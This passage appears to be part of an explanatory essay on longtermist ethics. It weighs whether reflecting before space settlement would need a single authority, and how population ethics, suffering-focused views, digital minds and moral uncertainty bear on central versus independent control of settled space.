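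A reader of *For A Deep Reflection* objects that long chains of reasoning go wrong unless people test them against experience, and concludes that humanity should reflect while it expands. But people could test many ways of living within the solar system before expanding. A failed experiment there would be easier to abandon than one that had spread to ten thousand stars.

MacAskill now uses a broader idea, viatopia. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines it as an intermediate stage from which society is well placed to reach one of the best possible futures, even if nobody yet knows what that future would be. A society that does not know its final aims can still benefit from wealth, knowledge, peace and low risk, just as a teenager who has not chosen a career can still benefit from a good education. MacAskill also wants viatopia to keep many futures possible and to let better arguments win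 over time. The long reflection is one form viatopia might take, though Ord imagined the reflection happening before superintelligence, while MacAskill describes viatopia as a guide to what should come after superintelligence.

MacAskill's provisional list also includes enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements. That requirement is in tension with keeping options open, because a society that protects its methods of reflection from every challenge has locked in those methods, which might be flawed.

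### Whether the delay already needs a single authority

Nobody can delay settlement for everyone while some people are free to leave. Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2020) argues that securing the delay might take a global government or a dominant state, and that creating one is the kind of momentous decision the reflection was supposed to consider first. Hanson's *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* (2021) goes further, arguing that many small choices add up within decades to changes that would be impractical to reverse, so preventing all irreversible change for centuries would take far more control than preventing a nuclear war.

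Ord replies in the discussion of *The Long (Self-)Correction* that neither he nor MacAskill proposed to stop all such change. They would delay only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading people through the galaxy. In *The Precipice*, Ord also preferred to keep binding international rules to the minimum needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. Limiting the rules this way answers much of Hanson's objection, since inspectors could look for starships without controlling how people lived. Stocker's objection remains, because somebody would still have to stop every ship.

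A treaty between several powers could delay space settlement for a while to allow time for reflection. If there were a 1 per cent chance per century that someone broke the treaty and began settling space, the delay would have a 90 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years, but only a 37 per cent chance of lasting ten thousand. A short reflection might therefore be possible without a single authority. A reflection lasting tens of thousands of years would need enforcement that no state or alliance could defy. Whoever controlled that enforcement would hold most of the power that the reflection was meant to keep anyone from taking too soon.

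The enforcers would also need a rule for when to stop. Hanson fears that people would grow used to a world of endless discussion and that a small group could veto every proposal to end it. If a hundred groups all had to agree, and each had an independent 95 per cent chance of being ready, the chance of agreement would be about 0.6 per cent. A simple majority would almost certainly agree, but it could then begin settling the galaxy even if the one group that objected was right.

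## Population and welfare under a single authority

Anyone who wanted to end the reflection and settle the galaxy would first have to decide how many people should live there and what their lives should be like. Independent settlements could each answer differently, but a single authority could impose one answer on every star system. Whether that would be very good or very bad depends partly on what makes a population good.

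### Four ways to compare populations

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Suppose a hundred people are alive, each with a well-being of 10, on a scale where 0 means a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. An authority can leave things as they are, add another hundred people at 6, or add a thousand people at 1, whose lives are barely worth living. Neither addition would affect the first hundred.

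| View | Add nobody | Add 100 people at 6 | Add 1,000 people at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 1,600 | 2,000 |
| Average | 10 | 8 | 1.8 |
| Critical-level, with the level at 3 | 700 | 1,000 | −1,300 |
| Person-affecting | no difference | no difference | no difference |

On the total view, the best outcome has the largest sum of well-being, so the authority should add the thousand people at 1. On the average view it should add nobody, because either addition lowers the average. Critical-level views subtract a fixed amount, here 3, from each person's well-being before summing. A life at 1 then makes the world worse even though it is good for the person who lives it, so the authority should add the hundred people at 6. Person-affecting views hold that an outcome can be better only if it is better for somebody. Nobody is worse off for never having existed, so these views give no reason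 to add anyone.

The total view leads to what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. In Parfit's version, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* (2006), however good the lives of ten billion people are, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. In the example, 1,100 people at welfare level 1 would be better than the original hundred at level 10.

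The average and critical-level views have awkward results too. On the average view, adding ten people in misery, each at −5, is better than adding the hundred people at 6, because it lowers the average from 10 to 8.6 rather than to 8. With a critical level of 3, adding the ten is also better than adding the thousand people at 1, because it lowers the total by 80 rather than 2,000. Greaves explains in *Population axiology* that every theory has some problem of this kind. Several theorems show that no theory can satisfy certain sets of conditions that most people find compelling.

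Some philosophers therefore accept the repugnant conclusion. Two of their reasons, according to the survey *Population Ethics*, are that people are bad at grasping how very many small goods add up, and that they tend to picture a life barely worth living as a bad one, although anyone living it has reason to be glad they exist.

### What delay would cost

On the total view, leaving a star's energy unused is a loss. Bostrom (2003) estimated how large this loss might be in *Astronomical Waste*. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains about 10<sup>13</sup> stars. If machines around each star could perform 10<sup>42</sup> operations a second, and simulating a human mind takes 10<sup>17</sup>, the supercluster could support 10<sup>38</sup> simulated people at once. Each century of delay in settling the supercluster therefore loses about 10<sup>38</sup>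 lives, or roughly 10<sup>29</sup> a second. A more cautious estimate, with ten billion biological people per star, still puts the loss at more than ten trillion lives a second.

Despite these numbers, Bostrom puts safety far ahead of speed, because the future could be so long. If the galaxies remain usable for a billion years, a delay of ten million years loses 1 per cent of the total, which is no worse than a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of losing everything. So on the total view, thousands of years of reflection would be worthwhile if they made the future even slightly safer. This argument alone does not support a single authority, since a bad one would also be an existential risk.

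On a person-affecting view, the lives that delay prevents no longer count, and extinction is bad mainly for the people it kills. In 2003 it would have taken an average of 40 years of life from each of about six billion people, which Bostrom considers comparable to poverty or disease. But he also thinks there is at least a 1 per cent chance that some people now alive will live long enough to enjoy the resources of space, perhaps for billions of years. Anyone who cares mainly about those people has to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk that they will die of old age while they wait, as all of them might during a thousand-year reflection.

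On the average view, the size of the future matters because, as Gottlieb (2023) points out in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, future people could be so numerous that they would largely determine the average for all of history. About a hundred billion people have lived so far. If ten thousand star systems held ten billion people each, a single generation would outnumber everyone before it by a thousand to one. The average would then depend heavily on how well an authority's subjects lived and very little on how many there were.

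### Three futures under central control

Outposts that only harvest energy, machines that generate pleasure, and virtual worlds full of people may work equally well as the safety measures that *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis* considers, but the four views rank them very differently. The table assumes that digital minds can be conscious.

| View | Energy outposts | Pleasure machines | Virtual worlds |
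|---|---|---|---|
| Total | a waste, unless somebody uses the energy later | excellent, if pleasure is what makes a life good | excellent, even if each life is barely worth living |
| Average | no loss | good only if each mind's life is better than average | good only if the lives are better than average |
| Critical-level | a waste, unless the energy later supports good enough lives | terrible if each mind's life is short | good only if the lives are above the critical level |
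| Person-affecting | no loss | no gain | a gain only for people now alive who can move in |

Outposts are the easiest case to change later. If they can store energy, or slow the rate at which stars burn their fuel, the only objection to them on the total view is the delay, and Bostrom's reasoning shows that even a very long delay need not lose much value. They become a disaster on that view if the authority never uses what it has saved.

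Whether pleasure machines would make a good future depends on what well-being is, as well as on how to add it up. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* distinguishes three accounts of well-being. Under hedonism, only pleasant and unpleasant experiences count, so a galaxy of blissful machines might be the best possible future. If knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty also count, the machines may lack almost everything worth having. If well-being means getting what one wants, the answer depends on what the machines want, which their designers would decide.

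Under critical-level views, the value of a population also depends on how its experiences are divided into lives. Suppose a machine creates a mind that feels intense pleasure for an hour and then shuts down, with a lifetime well-being of 0.01. With a critical level of 3, each such mind makes the world worse by 2.99, so a trillion of them would be a catastrophe. If the machine joined a thousand of these hours into one life, the amount of pleasure would be the same, but that life would have a well-being of 10 and make the world better by 7. It is usually obvious where one biological person's life ends and another's begins, but an engineer might be unable to say whether a program had run one mind for a thousand hours or a thousand minds for an hour each.

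In virtual worlds, the repugnant conclusion becomes a practical question about how to divide computing power. Bostrom's figures imply that one star could support 10<sup>25</sup> simulated people. Suppose each of them would have a well-being of 10, but the same star could instead support twenty times as many people with a well-being of 1. The total view favours the larger population because its total well-being is twice as great. The average view and a critical-level view with the level set at 3 both favour the smaller one.

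However, the total view favours meagre lives only if they produce more well-being than richer ones for the same energy. If doubling a mind's computing power more than doubled its well-being, an authority that followed the total view would create fewer, richer lives. Forethought thinks the best experiences may be far better than ordinary ones per unit of resources, which would make the repugnant conclusion less likely in practice. Nobody knows enough about digital minds to say which kind of life would produce more well-being. A single authority that chose wrongly could make the same mistake everywhere, whereas ten thousand independent settlements would probably try many population sizes.

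None of this would matter if digital minds could not be conscious. Gottlieb argues that only something capable of conscious experience can be better or worse off. If computers cannot have experiences, the inhabitants of the pleasure machines and virtual worlds have no welfare, however happy they appear, and an authority that moved everyone into a computer would unknowingly cause extinction.

On the total view it might be right to take that risk. Bostrom's estimates allow 10<sup>25</sup> digital people per star but only 10<sup>10</sup> biological ones. Even with a one-in-a-million chance that digital people could be conscious, a star that supported them would have a billion times the expected well-being of one that supported biological people, assuming that lives of both kinds are equally good. On the average view, a larger population is not better in itself. And if value levels off as the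 population grows, an authority could reserve half the stars for biological people and give up little of the possible benefit.

If digital people are conscious, the authority would also have to decide what it owed them. Forethought asks whether stopping a program counts as a death and whether death is bad in itself. If both are true, a billion pleasure machines that each ended a mind every hour would cause 24 billion deaths a day, each bad in itself.

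### One gamble or ten

A single authority could get these questions right or wrong for everyone, so choosing one resembles a gamble. Suppose settled space consists of ten equal regions. Under a single authority, there is a 50 per cent chance that all ten are excellent and a 50 per cent chance that all ten are worthless. If the regions govern themselves, each faces the same odds independently.

If value grows in proportion to resources, the two arrangements are equally good in expectation, since both produce five excellent regions on average. Independence only makes extreme results rarer. Ten independent regions would have about a one in a thousand chance of all turning out worthless, and the same chance of all turning out excellent.

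If each additional excellent region adds less value than the one before, the ten regions do better than the single authority. Suppose the value of the future is proportional to the square root of the number of excellent regions. One excellent region then has 32 per cent of the value of ten, and five have 71 per cent. The authority's expected value is still 50 per cent of the best possible, because it makes either all ten regions excellent or none. For the ten regions, weighting the value of each possible number of successes by its probability gives about 70 per cent.

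Value might level off because, as Bostrom mentions, diversity may be part of what makes a future good, and extra people may add less and less of it. It would also level off on variable-value views, a compromise between the total and average views, on which each additional person matters less as the population grows. But Forethought points out that the universe is probably vast and full of other civilisations. If value levels off over the whole universe, humanity's contribution is so small a share that value rises almost in proportion to it, and the gamble comes out nearly even again. The ten regions keep their advantage only if value levels off within humanity's own contribution. Forethought considers such views hard to defend, partly because they can favour one gamble over another that is at least as likely to reach every level of goodness and more likely to reach some.

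On the average view, the result depends on whether worthless regions are empty or full of people with a well-being of 0. If they are empty, one excellent region is enough to make the average high, and the ten regions have a 99.9 per cent chance of producing at least one. If they are full, the average rises in proportion to the number of excellent regions, and the arrangements are equal again.

Now suppose there is also a 1 per cent chance of terrible suffering, which comes out of the 50 per cent chance of worthlessness. Under the authority, all ten regions would suffer together, but independent regions would each face the chance separately. Let terrible suffering in all ten regions be ten times as bad as ten excellent regions are good, and let the harm grow in proportion to the number of regions affected. Finally, suppose each independent region has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe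 that destroys all ten, while the authority would prevent any such catastrophe. The table gives the expected value as a percentage of the best possible future:

| Gamble | Value proportional: authority | Value proportional: ten regions | Value levels off: authority | Value levels off: ten regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent or worthless | 50 | 50 | 50 | 70 |
| With terrible suffering | 40 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
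| With suffering and galaxy-wide catastrophe | 40 | 36 | 40 | 54 |

Suffering lowers every figure by ten points, because the expected number of suffering regions is the same in each case. But the chance that at least one region suffers is 1 per cent under the authority and 9.6 per cent with ten independent regions. Someone who thinks no amount of happiness could make up for even one such region should therefore prefer the authority, while someone who most fears a disaster that leaves nobody outside to help should prefer the ten regions.

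If the badness of suffering levelled off as the value of good things does, the ten regions would lose 31 points instead of ten and end up with 39, just behind the authority's 40. Forethought finds a limit on the badness of suffering implausible, because it would mean that a vast amount of extra suffering hardly mattered in a world that was already terrible.

If value is proportional to resources, the danger of a galaxy-wide catastrophe makes a single authority better than ten regions. The ten regions have a 90 per cent chance of avoiding such a catastrophe, so they lose about a tenth of their expected value. If value levels off as resources grow, the ten regions remain better until each region's chance of destroying everything reaches about 4 per cent.

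Most of the benefit of independence comes from the first few regions. Dividing space into ten thousand regions instead of ten would raise the levelled-off value in the simplest gamble only from 70 to 71 per cent. But if each region had a 0.01 per cent chance of destroying all the others, the same increase in regions would lower the chance that no region did so from 99.9 to 37 per cent.

### Views that put suffering first

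Suffering-focused views hold that preventing suffering matters much more than creating happiness. People with these views might fear a single ruler, many unsupervised powers, or space settlement under any government.

The case against a single ruler is that no one outside could restrain a malicious one. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* includes malevolent or retributive agents with powerful technology among the main dangers. But many of the other conditions that make vast suffering more likely are worse without a single authority. *Risk factors for s-risks* (Baumann 2019) lists weak security and law enforcement, and polarised or diverging values. Ten thousand settlements with no shared police and increasingly different values would have both problems.

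Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, objects to expansion itself. Settlers might fill other planets with wild animals, most of which die painfully soon after birth. They might simulate evolution or warfare in enough detail for the simulated creatures to feel pain. Large computations might also depend on "suffering subroutines", small programs that work enough like the brain processes behind pain that they suffer. Settlers could also rescue suffering creatures on other worlds, but Tomasik expects this to prevent much less suffering than expansion would cause. Life on a planet uses a tiny fraction of its star's energy, and a civilisation that used most of that energy for computing would create far more minds than it could rescue. Tomasik estimates a roughly 70 per cent chance that settling space would increase total suffering, not counting happiness.

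In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect powerful future agents to value some things we would also value and others we would be indifferent to. They think these agents are unlikely to value exactly what we consider bad. If so, the agents' deliberate choices should do more good than harm on average.

This argument does not cover suffering that nobody intends, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz get a much less certain result when they extrapolate from the present world. In their model of a civilisation like ours spreading humans and animals through space, total welfare is positive if each creature counts in proportion to its number of neurons. It becomes negative if they use the square root of that number, which gives small animals more weight. An authority with the best intentions could therefore settle the galaxy and make it much worse by giving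 small animals, such as insects, the wrong weight.

Staying at home might not prevent the suffering, because aliens could settle the same stars. Tomasik gives an example in which a human settlement wave guided by humane values causes half as much suffering as an alien one. If there is a 50 per cent chance that humane values stop guiding the wave, making it as bad as the alien one, human settlement causes 75 per cent as much suffering on average. Settlement is then better than staying at home only if the chance that aliens would otherwise come exceeds 75 per cent. An authority that reduced the chance of losing humane values to 10 per cent would lower this threshold to 55 per cent. But Tomasik warns that a singleton may not have humane values, and that competition with aliens could push it to build successors whose goals it cannot check.

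Tomasik recommends that people worried about suffering bargain with those who want to settle space, accepting settlement in return for strong protections, rather than try to stop expansion, which would probably fail. A ban on suffering simulations would be an obvious demand. The settlers would have to trust somebody to inspect every computer, so the bargain might require an authority with very intrusive powers.

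Knutsson argues in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* that exposing individuals to a risk of extreme suffering is especially problematic if they have not consented. The future inhabitants of ten regions cannot consent to the 1 per cent chance of terror that their founders accept for them, so this objection counts against independent founders as much as against a single authority. Without exceptions, it would also forbid having children, since any child might suffer terribly. A more moderate version would require founders to give future people some protection or means of escape, which is easier to promise if more than one region exists.

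### Self-government, variety and consent

Greaves notes that population theories usually compare well-being while assuming everything else stays the same. A single authority would change many things besides well-being.

Suppose a wise authority could run every settlement slightly better than its inhabitants could. If only welfare matters, the inhabitants should let it. Many people would still want to govern themselves, just as adults want to choose their own careers even if their parents would choose better ones. One reply is that self-government matters only because it makes people happier or protects them from bad rulers, so any estimate of welfare already includes it. If self-government also matters in itself, the authority must improve people's lives enough to make up for its loss. Leaving most decisions to the settlements would restore much more self-government than letting everyone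 vote for the authority, because each person would have only one vote in 100 trillion.

Variety may matter too. If the total view is right and one kind of experience produces the most well-being for its energy, the ideal future would repeat that experience in every galaxy. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft that grew out of MacAskill's work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, tries to avoid this result by giving an experience less value the more similar ones already exist. Suppose, for illustration, that each extra copy of the same excellent society adds half as much value as the one before. Ten copies would be worth about as much as two different societies. If an authority's ten excellent regions were all alike and ten independent regions were all different, the gamble would favour independence by about five to one.

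A torture victim's pain, however, seems no less bad because others have already felt something similar. *The Reified Referent* adds that valuing variety could encourage a wider range of experiences, including worse ones, at the expense of stability and calm. It is also unclear whether independent settlements would produce more variety. They might copy one another, while an authority could plan a thousand different societies, though only of the kinds its designers could imagine and were willing to allow.

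People who are free to move can benefit from the success of other regions. With ten independent regions, the chance that at least one is excellent is 99.9 per cent, compared with 50 per cent under the authority. Travel between stars might take longer than a human lifetime, however, so only people who live very long or can travel as data would benefit. People in virtual worlds could move easily, but only to other virtual worlds. If they could also leave for the physical universe and acquire resources there, they would regain the power that the arrangement was meant to keep from them.

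The hardest case is a population that the authority has designed to be content. For example, the digital people who maintain its machinery might be designed to love the work and have no interest in politics. When asked, they would all sincerely say they want nothing changed. This arrangement seems acceptable under both hedonism and the view that well-being means getting what one wants. Under person-affecting views it has no victim, because these people would not have existed with any other nature. Yet their consent is very weak evidence that the arrangement is acceptable, since their designers determined what they would say. Forethought suggests that owning a being with moral status may be wrong even if it enjoys its life and wants to do its work.

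A defender of the authority can reply that nobody chooses their own nature. Evolution gave humans a love of their children, and parents and schools shape what people want, but nobody thinks this makes all human consent worthless. However, the authority, unlike evolution, would benefit from subjects who never complained, and unlike parents, it might be able to prevent them from changing their minds. It would be fairer to give designed people the ability to revise their wishes, an accurate account of other ways to live, and a real chance to refuse. Some of them would then refuse, and the authority could hardly claim to have their consent if it were unwilling to accept that.

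### Choosing without knowing which view is right

People who are unsure which moral view is correct can score each option on every view, weight the scores by how likely each view is to be right, and add them up. For example, someone might think it equally likely that value is proportional to resources and that it levels off. In the last row of the gamble, the ten regions score 36 and 54 on these views, and their average of 45 is higher than the authority's score of 40 on both.

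But this calculation assumes that the best possible future is worth the same on both views. If it is worth five times as much on the view that value is proportional to resources, the ten regions' average falls to 39 and the single authority does better. Neither view determines how to convert its units of value into the other's.

In one of Forethought's examples, the rate determines which of two options is better. The cautious option offers a 90 per cent chance of a pleasant but small civilisation, a 5 per cent chance of a near-ideal future and a 5 per cent chance of extinction. The bold option offers a 70 per cent chance of the near-ideal future, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of a dystopia. If the gap between extinction and the best possible future counts equally in every view, the cautious option is much better. If the views are matched by how much their values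 typically vary, the cautious option is only slightly better. If they are matched in pairs, according to the kinds of choice on which they agree, the bold option is much better.

Treating the gap between extinction and the best future as equal on every view makes the view that value has no limit less influential if the universe turns out to be larger, and it is hard to see why it should. In the 1920s, astronomers learned that the reachable universe was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. Under this method, the discovery should have made that view a billion times less influential in choices about futures of a known size.

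An authority facing moral uncertainty has a clearer choice when a precaution sacrifices little on every plausible view. If it were unsure whether digital minds could suffer, it could avoid simulating pain until it knew more. If it were unsure how many people to create, it could begin with outposts that store energy, since it could populate empty stars later but could not undo the creation of a trillion miserable people. Waiting would lose little value on the total view and none on the average view. It would lose more on a person-affecting view if people now alive could have used the energy, so they might reasonably demand some of it immediately.

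The deeper objection is that very large stakes can overwhelm any attempt to weigh views fairly. *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney, 2020) finds that the case for prioritising the far future may depend on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs. Suppose that in each century there is a 0.1 per cent chance that an authority's founding decisions stop mattering. After a million years, the chance that they still matter is about one in 22,000. When multiplied by Bostrom's figure of 10<sup>38</sup> lives per century, even that chance outweighs everything the authority could do for the people alive when it was founded.

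Someone who finds this absurd can ignore very small probabilities or limit how much any one view counts. A supporter of the total view will reply that such a limit assumes the total view is wrong. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about a proposed authority, and on how likely each moral view is to be true, and still disagree about whether to create it.
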